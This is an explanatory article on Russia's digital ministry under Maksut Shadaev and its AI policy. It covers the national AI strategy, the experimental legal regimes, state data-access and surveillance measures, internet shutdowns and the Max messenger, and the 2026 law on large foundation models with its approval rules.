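# Russia's Ministry of Digital Development under Maksut Shadaev and its AI policy

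## The ministry, its minister and who else decides AI policy

Russia's Ministry of Digital Development, Communications and Mass Media (Mintsifry) oversees telecommunications, the post, the media and much of the state's digital systems. It also drafts much of the country's AI regulation. The ministry descends from the Soviet People's Commissariat for Posts and Telegraphs and has had its current name since 2018. Maksut Shadaev has been minister since 21 January 2020. Russia has never left AI policy to a single ministry, and Mintsifry did not lead on it in the first years of Shadaev's tenure.

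The ministry makes policy and writes rules. Roskomnadzor, the federal agency under it, supervises communications companies and the media and blocks websites and services. The ministry also runs platforms that other officials depend on, including Gosuslugi, the portal where citizens apply for state services, and GosTech, a shared platform for building agencies' information systems. These platforms give Shadaev some influence over AI that is largely separate from legislation, since an agency that wants an AI tool inside a state system may well have to run it on his ministry's infrastructure.

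Shadaev, who was born in 1979 and studied sociology, has spent most of his career putting Russian government online. After some years in internet companies, he became an adviser to the communications minister in 2004 and then a department head in the ministry. In 2008 he moved to the Kremlin as an assistant to its chief of staff, Sergey Naryshkin. He also advised Naryshkin when Naryshkin became speaker of the State Duma, the lower house of parliament. From 2014 to 2018 Shadaev was the Moscow Region's minister for public administration and IT. He then spent just over a year as vice-president for digital platforms at Rostelecom, the state-owned telecoms company, before Vladimir Putin made him a federal minister. Putin reappointed him in May 2024.

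Ukraine, Canada, the European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom and several other governments have sanctioned Shadaev since June 2022. The EU said his ministry had extended Russian digital and telecoms services into annexed Ukrainian regions and helped with mobilisation. The United States cited the administration of occupied territory, and Canada listed him among "Russian disinformation agents".

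### The national strategy of 2019 and its revision

Putin signed the decree approving Russia's National Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence on 10 October 2019, three months before Shadaev took office. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation, *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019). The strategy's goals are to improve quality of life, ensure national security and the rule of law, and achieve a competitive economy with a leading world position in AI. The government was to support research, software, data, hardware and training, and to build a system of regulation.

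The document set dates for its aims but almost no numerical targets, which the government had to supply later in an action plan. Russian microprocessors were to match foreign ones in speed and energy efficiency by 2024. By 2030, specialised data centres were to run on them and the shortage of AI specialists was to be over. The document favoured light regulation, warning that too much might slow the technology down, and called for simplified testing and easier access to anonymised data. It also envisaged officials handing some decisions to AI systems, except where a decision might infringe people's rights or the task concerned public safety.

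The revision came on 15 February 2024, with around 40 pages of amendments, according to the state news agency TASS. Russian chips were supposed to have caught up by that year, but the new text listed a lack of computing capacity among the country's problems, along with weak domestic products and too few skilled people. According to the new text, "unfriendly countries" were also restricting Russia's access to AI technologies.

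Putin also added numbers to the strategy itself. The table lists the main ones, as given in mednet.ru's *Правовое регулирование вопросов, связанных с применением технологий искусственного интеллекта в Российской Федерации* (2024), a digest of Russian AI law for the health sector.

| Indicator | 2022 | Target for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Combined peak power of AI supercomputers | 0.073 exaflops | 1 exaflop |
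| Addition to GDP from AI | 0.2 trillion roubles | 11.2 trillion roubles, cumulative |
| Companies' yearly spending on adopting and using AI | 123 billion roubles | 850 billion roubles |
| Yearly sales of AI development services | 12 billion roubles | 60 billion roubles |
| Papers a year at top-rank AI conferences | 113 | 450 |
| University graduates in AI a year | 3,048 | 15,500 |
| Workers with skills in using AI | 5% | 80% |
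| Citizens who trust AI | 55% | 80% |
| Priority industries highly ready for AI | 12% | 95% |

(An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second.) These targets differ in how easily they can be checked. Anyone with access to the machines can add up their computing power, which is supposed to grow nearly fourteenfold. The GDP figure depends on how an economist decides which growth to credit to AI, and the trust figure depends on how a pollster words a question. A government that wanted to report success in 2030 would find some targets much easier to reach than others.

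The revision also made "trusted" AI technologies compulsory in areas where a failure could damage Russia's security. Certification was to be voluntary for ordinary companies and obligatory for operators of critical information infrastructure. The revision left less room for machine decisions than the 2019 version. Under its principles, nobody may delegate a morally responsible choice to an AI system, including any decision that can affect a person's life or health, and a person or company is always responsible for the consequences. Much of the later debate over Russian AI law starts from these provisions on trust and responsibility.

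### How AI left the ministry and came back

In Russian administration, a strategy gets its money through a "federal project" with named managers, yearly targets and a budget. Shadaev did not run the one for AI, which lasted from 2021 to the end of 2024. The government's commission on digital development approved its founding document of August 2020, *Паспорт федерального проекта "Искусственный интеллект"* (Правительственная комиссия по цифровому развитию, 2020), which put Oksana Tarasenko, a deputy minister of economic development, in charge. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko oversaw the project.

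The economy ministry had taken over AI policy from the communications ministry, as Mintsifry was then usually called. Interfax's *Russian Econ Ministry creating artificial intelligence dept* reports Tarasenko's description of the department she was setting up to handle it. The economy ministry's own notice, translated in CSET's *Development of Artificial Intelligence*, presents the ministry as the government's main maker of AI policy. The notice also announced an AI subcommittee co-chaired by the economy minister, Maxim Reshetnikov, and Herman Gref, the head of Sberbank. Sberbank is a state-controlled bank that builds its own AI models, so one of the country's largest AI developers helped shape the policy from early on.

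The project paid for research centres (at least six a year), grants to small firms, pilot projects and teacher training. Its planners aimed to raise the number of AI specialists trained each year from 650 in 2019 to 4,241 in 2024, and the number of papers at top conferences from 33 to 90. According to the science ministry's notice *В 2024 году публикации по теме «Искусственный интеллект» превысили контрольные значения*, Russian specialists published 111 conference papers in 2024, and 165 articles in leading journals against a planned 90.

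That looks less impressive given that the revised strategy already puts the conference figure at 113 for 2022. If both counts use the same method, output did not grow for two years while the project was officially beating its target, and Russia now has until 2030 to quadruple that output.

Responsibility then gradually returned to Shadaev's ministry. In February 2024 the economy ministry still had a formal role, because the revised strategy required state corporations to send it their own AI strategies. The same revision moved the federal project into a new national project on the "data economy". Russia's national AI portal, under *National strategy*, lists Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko as the project's overseer and Grigory Borisenko, now one of Shadaev's deputy ministers, as its manager. By July 2026 Mintsifry was asking for wider powers, saying it needed them to carry out the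 project. The handover of the project and the general lead on AI therefore took place between early 2024 and mid-2026. The economy ministry kept a role in AI policy, partly because it had developed a legal instrument of its own.

### Experimental legal regimes

An experimental legal regime temporarily exempts approved participants from specified rules so that they can test a technology. The idea is that some rules, such as a traffic code written for human drivers, block new products by accident, and that it is safer to lift them for a few companies in one place than for everybody at once.

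Federal Law 123-FZ of April 2020 made Moscow the first place to host an AI experiment, set to run for five years from 1 July 2020. Companies on a city register could work under special conditions set by the Moscow government. The law also gave them access to anonymised personal data, including health data.

Federal Law 258-FZ of July 2020 made the method available across the country. In outline, a company, a sole trader or a public authority drafts a programme setting out what it wants to test, where and for how long, and which existing rules obstruct the test. It sends the draft to the Ministry of Economic Development, which seeks opinions from business representatives and the ministry responsible for those rules. The government as a whole then decides and issues a resolution, unless the test concerns only financial markets, when the Bank of Russia decides. A regime lasts up to three years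 and can be extended. When it ends, the government can drop the exemption or write it into ordinary law.

A programme can waive a government or ministerial regulation directly, but it can waive a requirement in a federal statute only where that statute allows it. Parliament therefore had to amend a set of statutes in 2021 before the regimes could have much effect.

The exemption also does not cover harm. A participant that injures somebody must pay compensation under ordinary civil law, and under the Civil Code the owner of a car or lorry generally owes it whether or not anyone was at fault. Ordinary law dealt poorly with cases where an AI system had made the decision and nobody could easily establish why. Правительство РФ's *Об утверждении Концепции развития регулирования отношений в сфере технологий искусственного интеллекта* (2020), the government's plan for AI and robotics rules up to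 2024, had already treated legal liability as one of the questions to settle and named unclear responsibility for injured patients as a key barrier in medicine.

Federal Law 169-FZ of July 2024 partly addressed the problem. Participants who test AI must now insure their liability for harm to life, health or property, and keep a record of the people who deal with the system. When harm occurs, a commission establishes the circumstances. The law does not specify how to divide the blame between a model's developer and the company that deployed it, and the insurance requirement applies only inside the regimes.

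The scheme has worked best for driverless lorries. No rule provided for them until October 2022, when the government approved a regime for the M-11, the toll motorway between Moscow and St Petersburg. The motorway has no crossings or pedestrians, which makes it about the easiest kind of public road for a machine to drive on. In June 2023, eight months after the approval, lorries from KAMAZ, the country's biggest truck maker, and other firms began carrying paid freight along it under automatic control, with an engineer in the cab in case of trouble.

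By the end of 2024 the government had approved more than a dozen regimes, most of them for drones and driverless vehicles. The method suits a machine that moves through a defined area and has an identifiable owner and an insurer who can price the risk. It is poorly suited to a general-purpose chatbot, which has users everywhere and can't be confined to a test area. The AI law of July 2026 is mostly about general-purpose models.

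### The centre, the subcommittee and the commission

Since 2025 the Kremlin and the government have added three coordinating bodies, one above another. The first was the AI development centre under the government, set up in June 2025 with Grigorenko in charge. According to www1.ru's *Artificial Intelligence Development Center to be Established under the Government* (2025), its tasks were to identify AI tools that already worked, spread them to other agencies and regions, and advise on methods. www1.ru's *The Center for Artificial Intelligence Development under the Government of Russia* (2025), which covers the centre's first meeting that August, also lists collecting feedback through Gosuslugi and proposing ways to remove barriers. This work is useful, but nobody has to obey the centre, and Putin himself said it lacked the administrative resources to manage the industry.

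His remedy was a body with more influential members. Alexey Dyumin, a presidential aide and Putin's former bodyguard, announced a presidential commission on AI and called the technology a matter of "state, technological, and, in general, value sovereignty". The Институт развития информационного общества (2026), a Russian institute for information-society research, published his remarks in early February. Putin signed the decree on 26 February 2026, according to TASS's *Putin establishes presidential commission on AI development*.

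Meduza's *Putin appoints FSB chief, defense minister and his ex-bodyguard* (2026) lists two co-chairs of the commission, Grigorenko for the government and Maxim Oreshkin, deputy head of Putin's administration, for the Kremlin. The other members include the defence minister, the director of the FSB (the Federal Security Service), the finance and economy ministers, Dyumin, Gref and a former Yandex executive. Shadaev is also a member, with the same formal standing as ministers who work mainly on other subjects. The commission, which first met on 15 May 2026, coordinates the work of federal agencies, the central bank and the regions on AI. It also analyses the "key risks and threats" from AI and coordinates measures against them, which gives the security services a regular place in discussions that a digital ministry might have preferred to keep technical.

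A government subcommittee on the development and adoption of AI sits between the commission and the ministries. The government approved its membership in March 2026, and Grigorenko also heads it. The subcommittee coordinates the use of AI in the economy, social services and public administration. The law firm KKMP, in *The Russian government has established a subcommittee*, describes the result as a three-tier system with the commission as its "unified headquarters".

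None of these bodies can pass a law, and nearly all their published tasks are described as coordination. Their influence comes from their members. Oreshkin can take a dispute to Putin, and Grigorenko, who is also chief of the government's staff, can take it to the cabinet. Grigorenko is the most important member to follow because he runs the centre, heads the subcommittee, co-chairs the commission and oversees the federal project. Shadaev's ministry does the drafting and much of the day-to-day management, but somebody above Shadaev will have to settle its disagreements with the defence ministry or the FSB.

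The ministry has been trying to gain more power, and in July 2026 it proposed changes to its own statute. Российская газета, the government's newspaper, listed the powers it wanted in *Минцифры наделяется полномочиями по развитию искусственного интеллекта* (2026). The ministry would take part in making AI policy and law, coordinate adoption across government and the main industries, choose priority areas, support the creation of large foundation models, review the regions' digital programmes and handle international cooperation. Most of these are powers to propose, advise and coordinate, and none would let Shadaev overrule another minister.

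According to CNews' *Минцифры получит полномочия координировать внедрение ИИ в России* (2026), the ministry's draft would also send federal bills and draft presidential and government acts, presumably those that touch on AI, through Mintsifry before adoption. This provision could matter more, because a ministry that sees every draft can delay or reshape the ones it dislikes, even without a formal veto. The ministry argued that Russia lacked systematic regulation of AI and that the rights and duties of people dealing with it were unclear. Experts CNews had consulted in August thought the job might be too big for the ministry.

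In late October the ministry split AI and big data into separate departments, with Borisenko in charge of both, according to the business daily Ведомости's *Минцифры выделило ИИ и большие данные в два отдельных департамента* (2026). The ministry was already planning up to 10 billion roubles a year in cheap loans and grants for AI pilot projects, according to Коммерсантъ's *Правительство рассмотрит расширение полномочий Минцифры по координации ИИ* (2026), published when the government put the statute changes on its agenda for 3 November.

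## Data access and internet controls since 2020

About a week after he became minister, Shadaev proposed giving law-enforcement officers online access to citizens' data without a court order. He was speaking at a meeting of the State Council, which advises the president. The law firm Pepeliaev Group's digest *Цифровая экономика* (2020) listed the data he meant: bank records, state databases, and information held by mobile operators and internet services. At the time, officers needed a court's permission to access these. Dmitry Peskov, Putin's spokesman, reacted cautiously, and Shadaev then said that people had misunderstood him.

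His other proposals that week sounded friendlier. By 2024, citizens would be able to see all the data the state held on them and who had received it, and nobody would spend more than three hours a year dealing with officials. All of this depends on connected databases that can immediately answer queries from both citizens and police.

### Access for the police and the security services

In February 2020, the FSB ordered several large internet companies to give it continuous access to their systems, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's FSB Tells Internet Firms to Hand Over User Data* (2020), which relayed a report by the investigative site The Bell. The companies were already on Roskomnadzor's list of services that must hand over users' data and messages on request.

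A year later the ministry drafted a narrower version of Shadaev's idea. The draft would have let investigators obtain the location and billing records of any mobile phone without a court order. Oleg Ivanov, a deputy minister, said the change would speed up searches for missing people "when it's a matter of hours". Lawmakers who had proposed something similar in 2018 said that about 120,000 people went missing each year and that roughly 90% of them were carrying a phone.

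The ministry had removed the clause that let operators share locations with volunteer search teams, so the draft helped only the police. Karen Kazaryan, head of the Internet Research Institute, thought officers could already get such data without much trouble and that the draft would mainly make the data easier to use in a criminal case (Meduza, *Every hour counts!*, 2021).

Court figures in the same article suggest that judges rarely refused such requests. In 2019 they approved all but about 700 of 514,700 requests to breach the secrecy of letters and calls, and about 97% of 268,000 requests for billing data. A court order still leaves a record of who asked and why, which matters because, as the ministry's critics pointed out, officials sell such data on the black market. The debate was still going on in April 2026, when the prosecutor general, Alexander Gutsan, said that warrantless access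 would help investigators but raised constitutional concerns, according to Meduza's *Russia’s prosecutor general says warrantless access to phone data would aid law* (2026).

Other parts of the state also sought more access to data. In 2022 the Interior Ministry wanted real-time access to bank and telecoms databases, according to Interfax's *Russian Interior Ministry may get access to bank, telecom operators' databanks* (2022). A bill that reached the Duma in September 2023 would have let the security agencies enter large companies' systems directly and even edit or delete some records remotely. The Big Data Association, whose members include Yandex, VK and Rostelecom, refused to support it, according to Meduza's *Russia’s Big Data Association refuses to back regulation bill* (2023). In December 2025 members of parliament added a clause to a bill about weapon permits to give the FSB free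 copies of any Russian organisation's databases from 1 April 2026. The Duma's security committee approved it, according to Interfax's *FSB to gain access to copies of Russian organizations' databases* (2025).

The ministry's role has mostly been to write the detailed rules. In June 2025 it published a draft anti-fraud measure that would give online marketplaces 24 hours to provide law enforcement with a user's phone number, location and purchase history, according to www1.ru's *Data of Russians about purchases on marketplaces proposed to be transferred* (2025). In May 2026 its new order for telecoms operators set out which customer details, including passport data, addresses and taxpayer numbers, the security services must be able to search through SORM, the monitoring equipment that every licensed operator has to install. Meduza's *Russia’s digital ministry expands the list of user data*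 (2026) gives the list.

Shadaev's ministry also argues for collecting less data. "Our goal is to stop storing any data on Gosuslugi by 2026," he said in PLUSworld's *Ministry of Digital Development may give up storing data* (2025). In September 2025 the ministry was discussing a bill to stop companies from processing more personal data than their business needs. It had a strong case because about 13 billion lines of Russians' personal data had leaked in the first eight months of the year, according to a monitoring service cited by www1.ru (2025). By then, however, the ministry was building a large new data store of its own.

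### The law on anonymised data

The bill behind that store dates from July 2020. It originally would have let companies use their customers' anonymised data with their consent. The Duma passed it at first reading, and the ministry then kept reworking it, according to the consultancy Acsour. The version that Putin signed on 8 August 2024, Federal Law 233-FZ, requires companies to give anonymised data to the state. Most of it took effect on 1 September 2025.

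Anyone who processes personal data, which includes practically every employer and shop, must supply an anonymised dataset when the ministry demands it. Government Resolution 1154 of August 2025 sets the procedure. The ministry must first justify its choice of data and estimate how easily somebody could identify the people in it. The FSB normally receives the justification and estimate at least 30 days before the draft demand. The FSB and Roskomnadzor then have 15 days to approve the demand. The central bank takes part in both stages if the data comes from financial firms. The president, the prime minister and the head of the FSB are among those who can change these deadlines.

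The company then strips the data of identity, with free software from the ministry or another program that meets the ministry's requirements, and sends the result to a state information system. The resolution allows five methods. (The examples are illustrations.)

| Method | What the company does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Replaces details with codes and keeps a table linking the two | A name becomes "48213" |
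| Changed content | Deletes details or replaces them with statistics | An exact salary becomes the district average |
| Decomposition | Splits the data and stores the parts separately | Addresses go in one file, purchases in another |
| Shuffling | Swaps records or groups of records around | Two customers exchange postcodes |
| Transformation | Generalises values and limits how many different ones appear | Age 34 becomes "30 to 39" |

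Codes alone give people weak protection, because anyone with the linking table can reverse them, and a few remaining details, such as a birth date and a postcode, may be enough to identify someone. The resolution therefore requires companies to keep the anonymised data separate from the original and ensure that nobody can reverse the anonymisation. Stronger methods, such as shuffling and generalising, also damage the patterns a model is supposed to learn. The level of protection will depend on the settings the ministry chooses for each dataset, and the public may never see those settings.

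Training AI models is one of the law's stated aims. According to the law firm Denuo's summary, *Russia introduces law on anonymised datasets* (2024), state bodies can use the data immediately, while businesses must wait a year after it enters the system. Individual users must be Russian citizens with no other citizenship and no outstanding conviction, and companies must be under Russian control. Nobody may copy a dataset out of the ministry's system, so developers must work inside it. The ministry may not build datasets from sensitive categories such as health or ethnicity.

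Access to a state database is probably of little use to a company training a large language model, because such models learn mainly from text and need far more computing power than the database's users are likely to get. A bank that wants to predict defaults or a city that wants to predict traffic has more to gain, although private firms will be working with data at least a year old.

Companies objected mostly to the breadth of the ministry's power. Its draft decree of October 2024 let the authorities demand data to deal with emergencies, terrorism and epidemics, and for economic and social research. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian state to gain greater access to personal data stored by businesses* (2024) quotes the Big Data Association as saying this allowed demands "for virtually any reason". According to the compliance site x-compliance.ru, the ministry's examples were deciding where to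 build roads and schools, and scientific work. These uses are sensible, but they don't resolve the association's objection, because "economic and social research" could cover almost anything.

Digital Economy, an industry group with more than 30 large organisations, asked the government to exclude data on foreigners that companies had collected outside Russia. It feared that including this data would cause trouble for firms with business abroad, according to www1.ru's *Rules for transferring personal data of foreigners to "State Lake"* (2025).

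Moscow has its own, looser rules under the AI experiment it has hosted since 2020. Companies there may send people's facial images and voice recordings to the city's system without their consent, according to the legal database DataGuidance. Mintsifry can also request data from the city's system, but only after the city has anonymised it.

### State data for training

The government also holds much non-personal information, such as archives, statistics and technical documents, and in 2026 several groups wanted it opened to AI developers. According to www1.ru, a version of the AI bill that Коммерсантъ saw in May would have given approved Russian models access to this information once the FSB and FSTEC, the technical security agency, agreed. In August businesses asked the economy ministry and Mintsifry for a closed platform with state data, Ведомости reported. Putin told the government in September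 to collect scientific and technical information in one place for training Russian foundation models. In October the ruling party, United Russia, asked the ministry to set an official list of the available data, according to the legal news agency РАПСИ.

The ministry published draft rules on data access on 27 November 2026, among the draft by-laws to the new AI law. Developers of models with sovereign or national status could use ready-made datasets and request data not yet in the catalogues. They would get no personal data or legally protected secrets, and would have to store and process data in Russia, according to the trade site Sostav. The ministry plans to bring in the main provisions from 1 March 2027, Коммерсантъ reported.

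The right to request missing data could be the most valuable part, because officials publish what is easy to publish and a developer may know better which archive would improve a model. Its value depends largely on how easily an agency can refuse a request, and "legally protected secrets" is a broad category in Russia. Much of the material is also still on paper. The day before the drafts appeared, Putin called for more digitisation of reliable sources, including archives, according to Life.ru, a news site that the ministry helps to fund.

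### Max and the foreign messengers

Since 2025 the state has been trying to move Russians from foreign messengers to Max, an app that the social media company VK unveiled in March of that year. In June Shadaev presented Putin with the idea of a domestic messenger that would combine messaging with public services, and Putin signed a law that month providing for a national messenger. The government then chose Max, and since 1 September 2025 sellers have had to offer phones and tablets with it preinstalled. By November VK reported more than 50 million registered users.

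The ministry has promoted Max, the messenger the government favours, most directly through Gosuslugi, the portal people need for taxes and medical appointments. It told Коммерсантъ that it was gradually ending text-message logins to the portal on mobile devices. This pushed people towards Max, which they could otherwise have ignored fairly easily.

Critics say Max will make it easier for the state to watch its users and control what they see. Peskov lent them some support in September 2025 when he said that every messenger, including foreign ones, was "transparent" to the security services. The New Times' *Dmitry Peskov stated that all messengers are "transparent" for law enforcement* (2025) adds that he had earlier wanted to keep Telegram and WhatsApp so that Max would have competition.

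Other officials were restricting that competition. In February 2025, Deputy Prime Minister Grigorenko had announced plans to stop officials using foreign messengers for work and companies using them with customers. He presented this as a measure against fraud, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian officials to be banned from using foreign-owned messengers amid security concerns* (2025). Roskomnadzor also cited fraud when it limited voice calls on WhatsApp and Telegram in August 2025. The ministry said calls would return if the two services obeyed Russian law. In February 2026, Roskomnadzor blocked WhatsApp and began slowing Telegram.

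Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov complained in March 2026 that staying off "hostile" platforms such as Telegram deprived Russia of a useful means of influence abroad, especially in neighbouring countries, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe (2026).

### Mobile shutdowns and the list of reachable sites

Russian authorities began cutting off mobile internet on a large scale in 2025, saying this protected people from Ukrainian drones. The VPN review site Top10VPN counted 37,166 hours of outages that year, affecting about 146 million people. That is nearly everyone in Russia, though most presumably lost their connection only occasionally. A year has only 8,760 hours, so the total must add up outages in different places, with an average of about four places offline at any moment.

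Kyiv Post's *Russia Moves to Give FSB Sweeping Powers to Shut Down All Communications* cited critics who noted that the shutdowns had reached regions where no drone had ever flown, often on an unclear legal basis. Roskomnadzor had at times denied ordering them.

A government bill that passed its first reading in the Duma on 27 January 2026 provided a legal basis for internet shutdowns. It required operators to suspend services when the FSB asked, and freed them from liability to their customers. The bill did not define the kinds of threat, the area or the length of a shutdown, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia prepares legal ground for Iran-style communication blackouts*. In *Russia’s State Duma advances bill allowing FSB to shut down internet* (2026), the Committee to Protect Journalists, a press-freedom group, called on Russia to drop the bill. Putin signed it into law in February.

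The ministry decides which sites stay reachable during an internet shutdown. It published its first list on 5 September 2025 and has extended it several times since. The first version included Gosuslugi, Max, VK's social networks, Yandex's services, several big online marketplaces and the government's own sites. The ministry said the list would spare people some of the inconvenience, and it does, for example by letting them order a taxi. The list also gives the ministry a say in which companies keep their customers, and Max works during a shutdown while its foreign rivals do not.

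### VPNs and foreign AI services

A VPN (virtual private network) sends a user's traffic through a server elsewhere, which gets around most blocks. Roskomnadzor blocks VPNs themselves, and its count of blocked services rose from 258 in October 2025 to 439 in mid-January 2026. Under a Duma law in force since September 2025, courts can also fine people who deliberately search for material on the official list of extremist content, with or without a VPN. Shadaev defended the rule, telling deputies that investigators would have to prove intent and that using a VPN would not itself be an offence.

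These limits also affect which AI people can use. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in Russia, so Russians generally need a VPN or a middleman to use them, and a VPN does not help during a mobile shutdown that allows only the sites on the ministry's list. Many people evidently still get access. Life.ru, for example, illustrated its article on training data for Russian models with a picture its staff had made in ChatGPT.

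## The 2026 AI law and the rules for approving models

In August 2025 the ministry worked with an industry alliance to draw up a concept for regulating AI. The bill it published in March 2026 would have regulated nearly everything to do with AI. Parliament passed a much smaller law in July, and most of its practical effect depends on draft rules the ministry published in November.

### From the March draft to Law 243-FZ

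The March bill covered every stage of developing, introducing and using AI systems in Russia, according to the law firm BGP Litigation's *Закон об ИИ в России* (2026). It set out people's rights, the duties of everyone from a model's developer to the company deploying it, and liability for harm. It also required AI content to be labelled and banned cross-border AI services. Developers could seek approval for their models as sovereign, national or trusted, and trusted models could be used in state systems and critical infrastructure.

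Lawyers, businesses and even organisations linked to the government criticised the draft. Kuteynikov and Popovets (2026), in *Russia’s AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability*, write that several interest groups appeared to have drafted parts of it independently. In their view, it solved none of the industry's legal problems but gave officials many new powers. According to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the presidential council on civil law objected that some provisions contradicted the Civil Code and undermined the foundations of copyright.

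In June the government replaced the draft with a bill about large foundation models and support for their developers. The bill omits the draft's trusted category, ban on cross-border services and liability rules. Outside the experimental legal regimes, Russia therefore still has no special rules on who pays when an AI system causes harm.

Deputy Prime Minister Grigorenko's office described the new bill's criteria on 25 June, according to Российская газета, and the Duma passed the bill on 8 July. The upper house, the Federation Council, approved it on 17 July, and Putin signed it on 26 July as Federal Law 243-FZ. When a senator asked how the government would avoid red tape in the detailed rules, Grigorenko promised "small steps" and said that technology comes first and rules afterwards, Российская газета reported.

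### Which models the law covers

The law defines a large foundation model as a program that learns from data and is meant to perform intellectual tasks about as well as people or better. It must also serve as a basis for other software, suit many different tasks and contain at least 1 billion parameters. This leaves out much of the AI that companies already use, such as recommendation systems and programs that recognise objects in images. Grigorenko told senators that the law dealt with large foundation models as a first stage, and that the support measures under discussion would suit Russian developers more generally.

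One billion parameters is a low threshold. Denuo notes that the large models businesses use today start at around 3 billion, and OpenAI's GPT-2 already had 1.5 billion in 2019.

The European Union classifies AI models mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Kuteynikov and Popovets explain that the European Commission's guidelines treat 10²³ operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, although the developer can contest this.

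The Russian and European measures can lead to different results for the same model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²² operations, roughly an eighth of the lower European threshold. It would be large enough for the Russian law but probably too small for the European rules on general-purpose models.

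A model's parameters are easier to count than the computation used to train it, which an outsider can only estimate or take from the developer's records. But a threshold based on parameter count puts a small model that runs on a laptop in the same class as the strongest models in the world. This matters less than it would in Europe, because developers of models above the Russian threshold have few duties unless they also seek one of the two legal statuses.

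The law also covers models that foreign developers make available to users in Russia. In *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026), the law firm Firm.One lists ChatGPT and DeepSeek alongside YandexGPT and GigaChat as examples of large foundation models. Anyone who provides such a model must tell users who owns the rights to its output and how they may use that output. The provider must also let users add a warning that AI made a sound recording, image or video.

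Social networks and similar sites with more than 500,000 Russian users a day must also offer a labelling function, though users don't have to use it. The government presented the law partly as protection against deepfakes, but fraudsters who fake someone's voice are unlikely to label the recording. Grigorenko said officials were still working on measures against deepfake fraud.

There are no specific penalties yet for breaking the law, according to sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026). For now, a foreign company that ignores these duties faces little risk under the law, although Roskomnadzor can block services on other grounds. Federal laws and presidential acts can set separate rules for defence, policing, diplomacy and public administration, according to the Moskva news agency.

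The law's general provisions, including its definitions and the division of powers among state bodies, took effect on 1 September 2026. The remaining provisions, which cover the two statuses and their developers' duties, labelling, notices to users and copyright, take effect on 1 March 2027.

### Sovereign and national models

Only a Russian company can obtain either status. The Russian state, a region, a municipality or Russian citizens with no other nationality must control more than half of its votes. The model must process users' requests and store data in data centres in Russia owned by Russian companies. It must also pass a check against Russian legislation and traditional values.

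Denuo points out that the ownership rule allows a foreign partner to hold a minority stake. A separate draft, described by Firm.One, may limit this option by making AI a strategic activity. Foreign investors would then need the government's consent for some deals, perhaps even in companies that only use AI in their products.

According to Denuo and Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), the statuses differ mainly in the origin of the model.

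| | Sovereign model | National model |
|---|---|---|
| Development | The Russian developer controls every stage | The Russian developer sets and changes the "essential characteristics", which the government will list |
| Foreign components | None | Allowed under an open-source licence, including whole models |
| Repeating the work | The developer must be able to repeat the whole process, including training and the model's starting values | No such requirement |

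A developer with either status must secure the model, write rules for operating and retiring it, and keep enough technical documentation to assess its safety. In return, the developer gets access to state data, priority for state support and a say in the country's AI ethics rules. The law leaves the government to decide the amount of money.

The copyright exception may be worth more than any of these. Developers of sovereign and national models may train on protected works without the owner's consent if they obtained a copy lawfully, or if the work is publicly available without a paywall or other technical barrier. Denuo expects such use to be free of charge. Nikolay Zhuravlev, a deputy speaker of the Federation Council, has already asked parliament to revisit the exception. The ordinary data law still applies to personal data in those works, so developers can't scrape everything they find.

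The government can also reserve some uses for models with a status. Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) gives government information systems as an example. If the government does this, organisations in those fields can keep using, until 1 September 2032, any models they were already using on 1 March 2027, provided the data stays in Russia. An agency that wants to use a Chinese open-weight model therefore has a reason to start using it on a Russian server before March 2027.

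### How a model would get approved

The ministry published the draft by-laws on 27 November 2026, saying it had written them with the industry. A developer would go through these steps, according to Sostav:

1. The Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences tests the model and issues an expert opinion.
2. The developer applies to the ministry, which checks the documents.
3. The ministry sends the application to the security bodies for their agreement.
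4. The subcommittee on AI makes a recommendation, and the government commission on digital development takes the final decision.
5. The ministry enters the approved model in a public register.

For the tests, the developer must disclose the model's architecture and number of parameters, confirm that its servers are in Russia and give the institute unlimited access to the model's API. The institute then gives the model test tasks and compares its answers with reference data, partly by using other AI models as graders. The federal budget pays for the testing. Only developers who want a status have to go through it, according to the independent channel TV Rain's *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей* (2026).

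The traditional values come from a presidential decree whose list includes patriotism, a strong family, mercy and collectivism. It is difficult to write a question about mercy that has a right answer, and whoever writes the reference answers or sets up the grading models will have considerable power over what the word means. The check against Russian legislation may have more effect on what chatbots tell people, because Russian law already punishes particular statements, for example about the army.

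The institute would update and publish the test tasks no more than once a year. Publishing them would have the advantage of letting outsiders see what the state considers an acceptable answer. It would also let developers train their models to pass those exact questions, so a good score may be weak evidence of how a model answers other questions.

The ministry has given up its final say over models since the summer. Under the scheme Ведомости reported in August, which Kuteynikov and Popovets also describe, accredited laboratories would have tested the models and Shadaev's ministry would have made the final decision. The November draft names one institute instead and moves the decision to the commission. A developer whose application runs into trouble would therefore have to persuade people above Shadaev, as well as the security bodies. The August scheme also had developers disclose their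 filtering mechanisms and laboratories try to get around the safeguards. Neither element appears in TV Rain's account of the November draft.

### Two test cases

T-Pro, a model from the Russian bank T-Bank, builds on successive generations of Qwen, the open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. It has no realistic chance of becoming a sovereign model, because T-Bank can repeat only its own later training. Alibaba has not published the data needed to repeat the original training.

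National status looks possible for T-Bank's model, because the law allows foreign components released under an open-source licence. Denuo cites Qwen as one that Russian businesses use. T-Bank would still have to meet the ownership, data-centre and values requirements. Its main difficulty would be showing that it determines the model's essential characteristics, since these may include the network's structure, which Alibaba designed.

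The criteria under discussion in August seemed to rule out T-Bank's model. They required exclusive rights to the architecture and to the code for training and running the model, according to a report by Коммерсантъ that Sostav summarised. T-Bank can't own exclusive rights to Alibaba's architecture. But the criteria also allowed some open-source components, so it was hard to tell where a component ended and the architecture began. The test looked strict enough that people in the industry estimated about 90% of Russian AI developers would fail to qualify, though that is probably a rough guess.

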